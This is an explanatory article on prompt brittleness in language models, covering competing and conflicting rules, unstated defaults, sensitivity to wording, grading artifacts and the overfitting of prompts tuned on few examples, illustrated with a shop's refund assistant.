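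With 40 rules in the system prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed 91% of the relevant ones and Claude Haiku 4.5 followed 27%. With all 3,200 in the prompt, both models followed only 5% of those same rules. Few developers write 3,200 rules, so this doesn't show that adding a 21st rule to a shop's prompt will hurt the other 20. Liu and colleagues also cite two studies of real configuration files that found no decline within the small range of sizes they tested.

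Tests of whether a model follows every rule matter to anyone who needs perfect compliance, but they don't show how much each additional rule weakens the others. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, between 10 and 160 checkable rules. By 80 rules, none of them produced a flawless answer, whatever the format of the list. *AGENTIF* (2025), which uses instructions from real agent applications, reports almost no perfect compliance once the instructions exceed 6,000 words. Yet even a model that followed each of 80 rules 95% of the time, independently, would give a flawless answer less than 2% of the time.

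It is less clear why rules compete. Liu and colleagues describe the effect with a simple formula, in which the chance that a model follows rule i in a file S is

q<sub>i</sub>(S) = θ<sub>i</sub> · g(A(S)).

Here θ<sub>i</sub> measures how readily the model follows rule i, A(S) is the total demand that all the rules make on the model's attention, and g is a discount factor that shrinks or stays level as this demand grows. Adding a rule therefore reduces compliance with all the others by the same proportion. Yang and colleagues didn't find this pattern. Compliance with some requirements collapsed, while compliance with most fell little or not at all. The formula also assumes that adding a rule never helps another, though a rule to ask travellers about their interests might well lead to more personal advice. Limited attention is a plausible explanation for the decline, but these experiments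 measure only the model's answers, not what happens inside it.

### Rules that conflict

The shop's original regression has a simpler cause. "Always refund items that arrive damaged" and "pass refunds above $100 to a human" conflict only when the refund for a damaged item is above $100, as with a $900 sofa. If the lamp cost less than $100, a developer who rereads that conversation won't see the conflict. A more careful fix would exempt damaged items from the 30-day limit but not from the $100 rule.

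In most conflicts, following both instructions is possible but difficult. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) calls these *soft conflicts*, as when a model must write 300 words without repeating any. It calls a conflict *hard* when no answer can satisfy both instructions. The researchers built lists of ten instructions for 538 questions and removed the hard conflicts they could anticipate. Even so, the share of instructions that Llama 3.3 70B followed fell from 88% with two instructions to 66% with ten.

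To see whether soft conflicts were responsible for the decline in compliance, Elder and colleagues tested the instructions in pairs and counted the answers that broke at least one of the two. They scored each list by adding up the results for its pairs and dividing by the number of instructions. The average score rose from 0.24 for lists of two to 2.03 for lists of ten, and lists with higher scores had lower compliance. They conclude that these conflicts explain part of the decline.

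The score rises almost entirely because longer lists contain more pairs. Each instruction has one partner in a list of two and nine in a list of ten. Dividing the scores by the number of partners gives 0.24 and 0.23, so the typical pair was no harder in the longer lists. The score also counts an instruction that is difficult by itself as a conflict with every partner. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), for example, GPT-4o met a requirement for a specific character count only 62% of the time when it was the only instruction, but always included a title. The correlation with compliance therefore reflects both conflicts between instructions and the difficulty of individual ones.

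Yang and colleagues used a more direct measure. They compared how often the models met each requirement with and without a second requirement in the prompt, and called the pair conflicting if the second lowered compliance with the first by more than 5%. About 11.4% of pairs conflicted. Asking for an explanation that beginners could follow conflicted with asking for a description of error handling or of the software libraries involved, lowering compliance by as much as 41.1%. Some of the smaller conflicts may be due to chance.

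This rate is much higher than the one Tafreshipour and colleagues found for plain contradictions, which appeared in about 1% of changed prompts, though theirs is a share of edits and this is a share of requirement pairs. The difference makes sense because a reviewer can spot "400 lines" next to "150 lines", but would normally have to run the prompt to find that writing for beginners conflicts with describing error handling.

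### What the prompt never settled

An edit can also break behaviour that no instruction asked for. The shop's system prompt never tells the assistant to state the refund amount. Suppose the assistant usually does so anyway, and customers rely on it. The developer then adds a line asking for warmer replies to people whose parcels arrive damaged, and the assistant starts writing sympathetic messages without the amount. The new line changed this behaviour without conflicting with any rule, because the prompt had left it to the model.

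The prompt was underspecified because it allowed replies with or without the amount. To measure the effects of such omissions, Yang and colleagues used prompts that each stated 10 of a task's 20 requirements, then checked the answers against all 20. Each requirement appeared in some prompts but not others, so they could compare how often the models met it when it was stated and when it was not. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini.

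Compliance was 22.6 points lower on average when the prompt didn't state the requirement. Still, in 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for format requirements, but 22.9% for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning about bad weather.

These defaults were less stable than stated requirements. Compliance with an unstated requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9% across prompts, more than twice the figure for stated ones. A model that met an unstated requirement 70% of the time on average would typically meet it about 61% of the time with one prompt and 79% with another, although neither prompt mentioned it.

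The contrast grew when the researchers excluded requirements that showed signs of conflict. Variation fell to 0.8% for stated requirements but stayed between 7% and 8% for unstated ones. Conflicts therefore seem to cause much of the instability in stated requirements, but not in unstated ones. For instance, safety advice for solo travellers didn't conflict with any other requirement, yet how often it appeared varied widely between prompts that didn't mention it.

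Part of this contrast may be a ceiling effect. If a model meets a stated requirement almost every time, its compliance rate has little room to vary, whereas a rate of 60% or 70% can move in both directions. A developer who relies on an unstated behaviour still faces the larger variation. The experiment also compared prompts with different sets of ten requirements, which is a bigger change than adding one sentence, so a typical fix may affect the model's defaults less.

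Developers have trouble noticing which defaults they depend on. Yang and colleagues estimate how many answers someone would have to read to discover a missing requirement. Suppose the requirement applies to 20% of messages, the model violates it in half of those, and the reader always notices. Then each answer has a 10% chance of revealing the problem. The chance of finding nothing in N answers is 0.9<sup>N</sup>, which first drops below 5% at N = 29. If the reader noticed only half of the violations, it would take 59 answers. The shop's developer rereads 30 conversations after each edit, which is just enough in the first case if those conversations resemble the real traffic.

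### Why not write everything down?

Models meet a requirement more often when the prompt states it, so stating a single important one, such as the $100 limit, is usually sensible. Stating every requirement is a problem because each addition makes the model less likely to meet the others, as happened with Yang and colleagues' lists of 19.

Each added requirement also creates more opportunities for conflict. A list of n requirements contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so going from 10 to 20 requirements increases the number of pairs from 45 to 190. If 11.4% of pairs conflict, the shorter list has about 5 conflicts and the longer one has about 22. A developer who checks the new requirement by itself won't see any of them.

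Much of the added text may bring no benefit. Yang and colleagues took requirements from published prompts and found that models already met them in about 65% of cases when the prompt didn't state them. A program that searched for a good subset of requirements to state produced shorter prompts with higher compliance on average. But leaving out a requirement has a risk, because compliance with unstated requirements dropped more often when the model changed.

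Liu and colleagues show mathematically why testing rules one at a time can mislead. They assign each rule a value when the model follows it and a small penalty for the text it adds to every session. If other rules had no effect on compliance, the best policy would be to add every rule that is worthwhile by itself, as long as they all fit. But if the model can follow only a limited number of rules on average, however many it receives, the total benefit has an upper limit while the total penalty keeps growing. The same policy can then become arbitrarily worse than choosing a good subset. The proof depends on the limit on how many rules the model can follow, and Arize's results suggest that this limit can be very high for simple rules. Liu and colleagues' own measurements are consistent with the theory: Sonnet 5.5 followed about 24 relevant rules per task with 200 rules in the prompt and only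 4 with all 3,200.

Yang and colleagues recommend including in the prompt only the requirements that the current model needs to be told, but testing every requirement the developer cares about, including those the model meets by default. The shop could then leave "state the amount of the refund" out of the prompt and still find out when an edit makes the assistant stop doing it.

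## Is this the same thing as sensitivity to wording?

A fix and a rewording are different kinds of edit. The developer adds "Always refund items that arrive damaged" to give the shop's assistant a new rule and change some of its answers. If the developer later rewords the rule as "When an item arrives damaged, always give a refund", every answer should stay the same. *Prompt sensitivity* is the change in a model's output or score when a prompt is reworded or reformatted but keeps its meaning.

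Brittleness and sensitivity to wording are hard to separate in practice because adding a rule also means choosing words for it. In an invented example, a developer writes the old prompt in four ways that mean the same thing, and they score 78%, 80%, 81% and 83% on the test suite. Four versions with the new rule score 80%, 81%, 83% and 84%, so the rule adds 1.5 points on average. But a developer who had written only one version of each might see a gain of 4 points, from 80% to 84%, or a loss of 3, from 83% to 80%, and would attribute the change to the rule.

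Developers also reword prompts without meaning to change anything, as in many of the edits that Tafreshipour and colleagues collected.

It can be hard to tell whether two sentences mean the same thing. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, points out that deleting "not" from an instruction keeps nearly all of its words but reverses its meaning. "My dog is sick" can often replace "my chihuahua is sick", but "I dislike dogs" can't replace "I dislike chihuahuas", because the speaker may like other dogs. The reliability of a prompt sensitivity measurement therefore depends on how well it checks that the reworded prompts kept their meaning.

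A rewording can also settle something the original left underspecified. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) calls failures caused by such underspecification *specification fragility* and distinguishes them from prompt sensitivity.

### The early experiments

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts. They varied the capitalization of labels such as "Passage", the punctuation after a label, and the spaces or line breaks between parts. For each of 53 tasks, they sampled ten layouts and measured the *spread*, the gap between the best and worst accuracy.

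The median spread across several open models was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, with LLaMA-2-13B. GPT-3.5, tested with 320 layouts, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Later papers often repeat the figure of 76, but the medians better represent a typical task.

Layout also affected comparisons between models, because a layout that suited one model often didn't suit another. In about 14% of cases where either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one layout, the other model led by at least 2 points in a different layout.

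In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) studied wording rather than layout. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks and checked the results by hand, which left about 200 valid versions per task. They also used human-written paraphrases for 14 other tasks. The study covered 39 tasks, 20 models and about 6.5 million test instances.

The paraphrases agreed strongly on which models were best in only 2 of the 25 tasks. Small edits could have large and opposite effects on different models. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's performance by 28% on average, but raised the performance of Flan-T5-XL, a bigger version of the same model, by 46%.

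*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao et al., 2024) measured how badly a model does with the least favourable wording. For Llama-2-70B-chat, the gap between the best and worst prompts reached 45 points, and the worst score was 9.38%, as Sadrieh (2026) reports in a master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*. The 70B model did better on average than the 7B one but varied slightly more between prompts. A developer who writes one prompt is unlikely to hit on the worst wording for every question. The worst-case score is more relevant to customers' messages, because thousands of customers will between them find many ways to ask for a refund.

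### Separators, typos and newer models

These early experiments all used models that are now very old, but researchers have since found large effects in newer ones. Prompts often contain a few worked examples with a separator between them. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 characters as the separator. On the exam questions in MMLU, the gap between the best and worst character was 16 to 29 points for four open models and 46 points for GPT-4o, which scored 79% with "@" and 33% with "?".

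GPT-4o averaged 69% over the 30 characters with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and one outlier, the question mark, accounts for more than half of the variance. Part of the problem was probably ambiguity about where each example ended. When Su and colleagues added a line naming the separator, average accuracy rose in every case they report, including by 14 points for a Qwen model on MMLU.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, made several kinds of changes to multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. They included two commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. For each kind of change, the table gives the largest drop in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks:

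| Model | Typos and other changes to words | Extra characters around the prompt | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |

Paraphrasing is the closest of these to what a developer does when rewriting a rule, and it did little harm to most of the models. GPT-5 lost more, but its reasoning was set to the minimum. Romanou and colleagues note that GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier by using plainer language. Typos and missing words are more relevant to what customers type. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step improved its accuracy but only reduced the average drop from such errors from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

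*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also reports results for GPT-5, which scored 95.9% on IFEval, a test of simple instructions such as a minimum length. The researchers then built ten related prompts for each of the 541 test cases and counted a case as passed only if the model passed all ten. GPT-5's score fell by 18.3%, to about 78%. Some drop is expected when a model must pass ten prompts instead of one, and independent errors at the original rate would have lowered the score further, to 66%. Many of the related prompts also change the task, for example by asking for around 450 words instead of at least 400, so the drop doesn't measure sensitivity to wording alone.

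### One rule in different words

The experiment most like writing a fix comes from Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*. They gave models 100 short questions and required answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The question, the number and the program that counted the words stayed the same, and only the sentence stating the rule changed. These are the average results for nine models:

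| Wording of the rule | Answers with the right length |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 54.9% |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words. | 48.2% |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N. | 36.7% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 33.8% |

Chance doesn't explain these gaps, because the first wording scored almost the same in two separate runs with a slightly larger group of models (49.5% and 49.2%). The instructions were also clear to people. All five human judges agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" demanded exactly N words, but the models' compliance rate was 12 points lower than with the plain version. The wording also changed how the models ranked, with Claude Opus 4.8 first on the plain wording and fifth on "Use no word count except N."

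These results don't support a general rule against negative phrasing. "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" did as well as the plain wording, while an affirmative sentence with the number at the end did almost as badly as the "avoid" version. When the rule was to produce valid JSON, a format that software can read, the "avoid" version did best, with 20.6% compliance against 13.1%.

Counting words is an unusually delicate task because an answer one word too long fails. When Zhan and colleagues accepted anything from 8 to 12 words, the gap between the plain and "avoid" versions shrank to about 9 points. A rule about refunds might depend even less on its phrasing, but this experiment didn't test such rules.

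Other recent tests have found small effects. *KairosAgent* (2026) describes a forecasting system whose system prompt tells a model how to use its tools. Rewording those instructions changed accuracy by +0.2, −2.0 and +1.7 points in three subject areas. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), researchers asked four models whether to attend first to a living being or to an object, then repeated 262 of the questions with reworded versions that two other models had checked for the same meaning. They found no statistically reliable shift in the four models' overall preferences.

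### How much comes from the grader?

Some of the measured sensitivity may come from the scoring method. Sclar and colleagues mostly used *option ranking*, which compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers instead of scoring a written reply. On tasks from the BIG-bench collection, Mizrahi and colleagues accepted only an exact match with the expected text. Both methods can mark a model wrong when it would have given the correct answer in different words.

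Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that rigid scoring explains much of the sensitivity reported in the literature. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and compared rigid scoring with grading by another language model. The grading model saw the question, the right answer and the reply, and judged whether the reply matched the right answer in meaning.

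On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under option ranking ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to half a point when a model graded the answers instead. The ranking of the four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

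A fixed rule can do as well as a model grader if somebody designs it for the task. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the program recognised equivalent expressions, and the ranking of models was about as stable as when a model did the grading. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that, in option ranking, differences between a model's English and Spanish results tended to shrink when the program scored several phrasings of each answer and kept the best score.

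This is a strong objection to the older figures, especially the extreme ones. It may also apply to some of the losses that Su and colleagues measured with standard automatic scoring. It is much weaker against Zhan and colleagues' results, because they asked for an exact number of words, so the word count was itself the requirement.

A strict grader can also be appropriate when software has to read the reply. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) gives an example where a prompt describes a patient and asks for JSON with a field called "answer". After a change to the prompt's vocabulary, the model still made the right diagnosis but called the field "My answer is". A doctor would hardly notice the difference, but a program looking for the "answer" field would not find it. When the sentence structure changed, the model gave the wrong diagnosis.

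Alkaeed tested older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, and found that they handled synonyms better than reordered sentences. But the substituted words didn't always mean the same thing as the originals. One example replaces "auscultation" (listening to a patient's chest) with "stethoscope", so some of the errors may come from a change in meaning.

### Steady averages, unsteady answers

Hua and colleagues mainly measured whether average scores stayed the same, but a developer looking for regressions needs to know whether individual answers did. In their human check, people marked the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, the replies were right under some templates and wrong under others. For GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, that share was 48%. Better grading had removed most of the variation in the averages, but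 many individual answers still depended on the template.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, show the contrast more directly. They asked GPT-4o each GPQA Diamond question 100 times with each wording, so they could compare success rates on individual questions. Beginning with "Please" instead of "I order you to" changed the success rate by up to 60 percentage points on some questions, far more than chance would normally produce over 100 attempts. But the change helped on some questions and hurt on others, and the two wordings did about equally well across the whole set.

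In Sadrieh's experiments with four models, the interaction between the wording and the example accounted for 54% of the variation in results on individual examples. The same phrasing helped with some examples and hurt with others, and it was rarely the best or worst for all of them. Rewording a prompt therefore fixes some cases and breaks others, even when its rules stay the same.

*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) measures how often rewording a problem changes a model's answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Eight open models answered 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, along with about 20 rewordings of each problem. A language model graded the answers and accepted equivalents such as "a dozen" for "12". On average, the models got 46% of the problems right in the original wording but wrong in at least one rewording, and 29% wrong in the original wording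 but right in at least one rewording.

These totals are high partly because each problem's answer had about 20 chances to change. Among the individual types of rewording, extra white space broke 12% of correct answers, while splitting a problem into a series of smaller questions broke 49%. Thakur and colleagues found that stronger models lost more correct answers than they gained, but a model that starts with 95% of its answers correct has few wrong ones left to fix.

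Some of the rewordings may have damaged the problems. The researchers used a language model to check that the answer stayed the same, but did not compare its decisions with human judgements. In one example, a model replied that it didn't have enough information to work out the total thickness of four books, which would be sensible if the rewording had left out a measurement. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but strict matching is unlikely to have caused most of the changes, because the grader was flexible.

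The small average changes in *KairosAgent* could also hide many altered answers.

### Training models to ignore wording

One way to reduce sensitivity is to train a model on the same examples in many phrasings. Training adjusts the model's *parameters*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and different phrasings can require opposite adjustments to the same parameter. Sadrieh found such a conflict for 57% of the parameters, and averaging the adjustments in the ordinary way cancelled out about a fifth of the total.

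Sadrieh's two methods, Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE, decide by majority whether to raise or lower each parameter, then average only the adjustments that agree. When training updated the whole model, these methods nearly halved the variation between phrasings on individual examples, with little loss of accuracy. Training on more phrasings raised accuracy but didn't reliably reduce this variation. Another approach penalises a model for giving different answers to different phrasings, but its benefits didn't carry over from the training tasks to the test tasks.

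Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended ones, then trained models on all four versions. The share of questions that one model, GLM4-9B, solved in every form rose from 12.1% to 19.6%. Rewriting only 30% of the training questions often gave most of the benefit, whereas additional multiple-choice training helped little.

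Even after this training, GLM4-9B failed four out of five questions in at least one form. Wording is only part of the reason, because producing an answer is harder than judging whether a statement is true, and some questions were too hard for the model in any form.

Training does not always help. Su and colleagues trained a small Llama model on text with varied separators, and it remained just as sensitive to them. They suspect the training failed because its data contained no prompts with worked examples. Most developers who rent a model can't retrain it in these ways. They can instead generate several answers and reject the bad ones. This worked best of the remedies Dong and colleagues tried, but it costs more for every message.

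### What low sensitivity would mean for a fix

Even if the shop's assistant responded only to the meaning of its prompt, it would refund the $900 sofa however the developer phrased the rule about damaged items. Only a change to the rule itself would prevent the refund. The assistant might also fail to apply some rules in a long prompt, and asking it for warmer replies could still make it leave out the refund amount.

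With low sensitivity, the developer could tidy up the prompt without worrying about the results, and could be more confident that a regression after a fix came from the new rule. But both benefits would require individual answers to be stable, not just the average score.

With today's models, the developer can learn something similar by writing the new rule in several ways and running the broken case with each version. If the sofa case fails every time, the rule itself is probably the cause. If it fails with only one version, a different phrasing may be enough. Testing just one alternative wording can miss a lot, though. In Thakur and colleagues' experiment, a single rewording revealed only 30% of the problems whose results changed under the full set of rewordings, while five revealed 74%.

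## Why does a prompt tuned on a handful of examples overfit?

A developer who has written several versions of a rule will naturally run them all and keep the one with the highest score. That score usually overestimates how well the prompt will work on new inputs, because the version won partly by luck. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) calls the usual practice of reading outputs and revising the prompt "manual overfitting", because it doesn't test the prompt on held-out examples.

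### The best of 20 prompts

Suppose the online shop's developer tries 20 prompts on the same 10 conversations. Suppose also that each of the 20 would handle exactly 70% of all customers' messages correctly, so there is no best prompt to find. The chance that a given prompt scores 9 or 10 out of 10 is

10 × 0.7<sup>9</sup> × 0.3 + 0.7<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.149.

If the 20 scores are independent, the chance that at least one is 9 or 10 is 1 − 0.851<sup>20</sup>, or about 96%. The top score averages 9.4 out of 10, so the developer will typically believe that a prompt with 70% accuracy is about 94% accurate. Statisticians call this overestimate the *winner's curse*.

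In this example the winning prompt is no worse than the other 19, and the only harm is that the developer expects too much of it. Real candidates differ in quality, so luck can also lead the developer to choose a worse prompt over a better one.

The 96% holds only if the scores are independent, but all 20 prompts are tested on the same 10 conversations. If those conversations are unusually hard, every prompt does badly. In the extreme case where all 20 prompts give the same answers, trying 20 is the same as trying one, and the chance of seeing a 9 or 10 falls to 15%.

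Real prompts lie somewhere in between. Suppose every prompt gets the same half of all messages right, no prompt gets the hardest tenth right, and each prompt has an independent 50% chance on each of the rest. Every prompt is still 70% accurate. But about a quarter of the time, the 10 conversations will include at least two of the hardest kind, and then no prompt can score 9. The chance that at least one of the 20 prompts scores at least 9 falls to about 59%.

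### How far off can the scores be?

A standard result in probability, Hoeffding's inequality, limits how misleading a score can be. Take one prompt with true accuracy p, and let p̂ be its accuracy on n examples picked at random from real traffic. Then the chance that the two differ by t or more is at most

2e<sup>−2nt²</sup>.

With K prompts, the chance that at least one score is off by t or more can't exceed the sum of the K separate chances, which is at most 2Ke<sup>−2nt²</sup>. Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for t gives

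t = √( ln(2K/δ) / 2n ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, each of the K scores, including the winner's, is within t of its prompt's true accuracy. The sum is a valid upper limit even if the scores aren't independent, so the prompts can share their examples.

The table uses K = 20 and δ = 0.05. The last column is for the earlier example of 20 prompts that are all 70% accurate, with independent scores.

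| Examples | Guaranteed margin | Average top score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.58 | 94% |
| 200 | ±0.13 | 76% |
| 1,000 | ±0.06 | 73% |

The margin covers the worst case, so the typical error is smaller. But with 10 examples the margin guarantees very little, because the winning prompt could score 90% and have a true accuracy of 32%.

The number of examples matters much more than the number of prompts. With 200 examples, trying 2,000 prompts instead of 20 widens the margin only from 0.13 to 0.17, because K, the number of prompts, appears inside a logarithm. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

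### When the author reads the failures

The guarantee assumes that the developer chose all 20 prompts before seeing any results, but most people read the failures and then write the next prompt to fix them.

In an extreme case, a developer with 200 examples tries one prompt, then pastes all 200 messages and their correct answers into a second one. For two prompts and 200 examples, the formula gives a margin of about 10 points. But the second prompt could score 100% on those 200 messages and only 70% on new ones, a gap of 30 points. The formula fails because it counts only the two prompts the developer wrote. A different sample of messages would have led to a different second prompt, so a valid count would have to include every prompt the developer might have written after reading any possible sample.

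Writing a rule to fix one failed example is a milder form of pasting its answer into the prompt. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) used GPT-5 to optimise prompts for smaller models and measured how much access to the test examples can inflate a score. In one experiment, accuracy on those examples was 95.3% when GPT-5 could see them and 73.4% when it couldn't.

In the main experiments, the optimiser chose between prompts using 14 to 32 selection examples and never saw the test examples. Across 17 runs, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 percentage points on the selection examples and 5.2 points on the test examples. Selection accuracy rose in 12 of the runs, but in 3 of those 12, test accuracy fell. For example, when GPT-4o-mini judged whether statements were hearsay under US law, its accuracy rose by 12 points on the 25 selection examples. On 49 test examples, the new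 prompt fixed 8 cases and broke 9.

A held-out set removes the need to count possible prompts. The held-out examples had no influence on the final prompt, however the developer arrived at it, so K is 1. With 200 held-out examples, the margin is about 10 points, as long as nobody then edits the prompt in response to the result.

### Gaps that researchers have measured

Some of the first prompt optimisers produced gaps of this kind. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed a model earlier prompts with their scores and asked it for better ones. By default, a run produced up to 1,600 prompts. The optimiser used at most 50 examples from each task in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and accuracy on those examples was often 5% to 20% higher than on the test. Luck alone could produce a gap that large. If all 1,600 prompts were 70% accurate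 and their scores were independent, the best would score about 90% on 50 examples.

The gap between tuning and test scores could be much smaller when prompts were tuned on about 260 school maths problems. For example, the prompt "Let's do the math!" scored 78.2% on those problems and 76.3% on the test.

By default, the researchers didn't set aside separate examples for choosing the final prompt. They argued that overfitting does less harm when all candidates overfit to a similar extent, because the highest-scoring prompt is then still the best. In the two runs where they checked this, accuracy on separate examples rose and fell with accuracy on the tuning examples. But those accuracies are averages over many prompts, so they show that the optimiser was making progress, not that the top-scoring prompt was the best.

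Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, provides a case where prompts with the same score were not equally good. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, in the roles of a skeptic, an advocate and a subject expert, judged whether evidence supported a claim. An optimiser rewrote their prompts one at a time, in different orders. The version that began with the skeptic and the version that began with the expert tied on the development set:

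| Prompts | 24 development examples | 120 held-out examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.5% | 53.33% |
| Skeptic first | 66.7% | 59.17% |
| Expert first | 66.7% | 50.83% |

Both new versions got 16 of the 24 development examples right, one more than the original. On the held-out examples, their scores differed by 8.34 points, and the expert-first version did worse than the prompts it was meant to improve.

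Overfitting explains only part of the drop between the columns. The original prompts also lost 9 points, so the held-out examples were probably harder. The skeptic-first version lost about 8 points and the expert-first version 16, so only the expert-first prompts show clear signs of overfitting.

The 8.34-point difference may also be an overestimate, because it is between the best and worst of seven new versions on the held-out set and so is subject to the winner's curse. Repeated runs of the original prompts varied by about 3.3 points, and the skeptic-first version's gain over the original was no longer statistically significant once Ji corrected for testing seven alternatives. Still, the result shows how coarse a set of 24 examples is. Each example is worth more than 4 points, so prompts of quite different quality can easily tie.

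### Stored answers and bad luck

A prompt can overfit because it was chosen after scoring well by luck, or because it contains details of particular examples. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, tried to separate the two causes. They tuned the prompts of a research assistant, built on GPT-5.4, that searches a collection of news articles and writes reports with citations. An optimiser called GEPA used the results on 24 training questions to propose edits. The researchers chose the prompt that scored best on 24 other questions, then tested it on 500 more. No topic appeared in more than one of the three sets.

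Model graders scored each report from 0 to 1 on its answer and citations. The chosen prompts raised the average score by 0.202 on the 24 questions used to choose them, but by only 0.079 on the 500 test questions. Of the 500 test reports, 147 scored lower than before.

Nearly half of the text in the winning prompts consisted of training questions that the optimiser had copied in with their answers and sources. The copied answers probably didn't cause the gap, because the questions used to choose the prompts came from other topics, where those answers could hardly have helped. They didn't seem to help even on the training questions, where the score rose by only 0.090 and the share of correct answers stayed at 92%. With 24 questions, the 0.090 could easily be off by 0.1 in either direction, so a small benefit is still possible.

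Lumer and colleagues therefore blame the winner's curse, because the optimiser had picked the best of seven candidates on a few questions, using graders whose scores vary. Two more runs with different random choices support this explanation. Over the three runs, the difference between the two gains ranged from 0.034 to 0.160, and luck is more likely to produce such variation than memorised answers, which would give a steadier benefit.

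However, the winner's curse can't explain every bad result, because it makes a prompt look better than it is without making it worse. In *MAGE* (2026), prompts that GEPA had tuned on 30 examples scored 34.0% on the test, while the starting prompt scored 62.4%, so some of the edits must have done harm.

When a prompt is tuned on a larger set of examples, there isn't always a visible gap between its results on those examples and on new ones. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026), an automated process refined prompts on 150 clinical notes, and agreement across prompts was about the same on 150 held-out notes. The study didn't measure accuracy, so it is only indirect evidence about errors.

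### The case that prompts generalise well

Some researchers think that prompts are unusually resistant to overfitting. In *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023) observed that prompts tuned heavily on one set of images can still do nearly as well on new ones. They explain this with a *PAC-Bayes* ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bound.

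A prompt author who reads the failures writes new prompts that depend on the examples. One solution is to count every possible prompt up to some length. That list doesn't depend on the examples, so the guarantee covers whichever prompt the author ends up with. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000<sup>20</sup> prompts of 20 tokens, and with 200 examples, the margin for a list that long would be about 74 points.

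This count treats a sensible instruction and 20 random tokens as equally likely. A PAC-Bayes bound instead gives each prompt a probability P, called a *prior*, before anyone looks at the examples. Akinwande and colleagues took P from a language model, which gives ordinary sentences a much higher probability than gibberish. With probability at least 1 − δ, every prompt then satisfies

true error ≤ measured error + √( (ln(1/P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1) ).

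The term ln(1/P) measures how surprising the prompt is. It is small for a short, natural instruction and large for a prompt that stores the answers to 200 unrelated cases, because such a prompt has to contain a lot of text that nobody could have predicted. The larger the term, the larger the gap the formula allows between measured and true error. If a prompt with a small ln(1/P) does well on many examples, it can't have done so by memorising them, and luck is an unlikely explanation.

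Akinwande and colleagues tested this with CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with a short text for each class. To imitate a prompt engineer who tunes too much, they wrote a program that built each text by trying every token in the vocabulary and adding the one that gave the fewest errors. The table shows error rates for the larger of two CLIP models. The last two columns give the highest true error that each method allows.

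| Image collection | Training error | Test error | Limit from counting all prompts | PAC-Bayes limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 2.8% | 12.8% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.2% | 18.0% | 47.1% | 26.6% |
| ImageNet (handwritten prompts) | 24.3% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 31.9% |

These limits are very close to the real test errors. The researchers also gave some of the CIFAR-10 training images random labels. An ordinary neural network can reach high training accuracy on such data by memorising the labels. With prompts of five tokens per class, training and test accuracy both fell as the share of random labels grew, so the search couldn't memorise the random labels.

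### How many examples the argument needs

Those experiments used thousands of images, while many developers have only a few dozen examples. When Akinwande and colleagues gave the program 20 images per class, the prompts overfit. On CIFAR-10, with 200 images, the error was 2.0% on the training images and 13.8% on the test images. On CIFAR-100, with 2,000 images, it was 15.6% and 36.7%. The PAC-Bayes bounds on test error were about 63% for both datasets, which was correct but too loose to be very useful.

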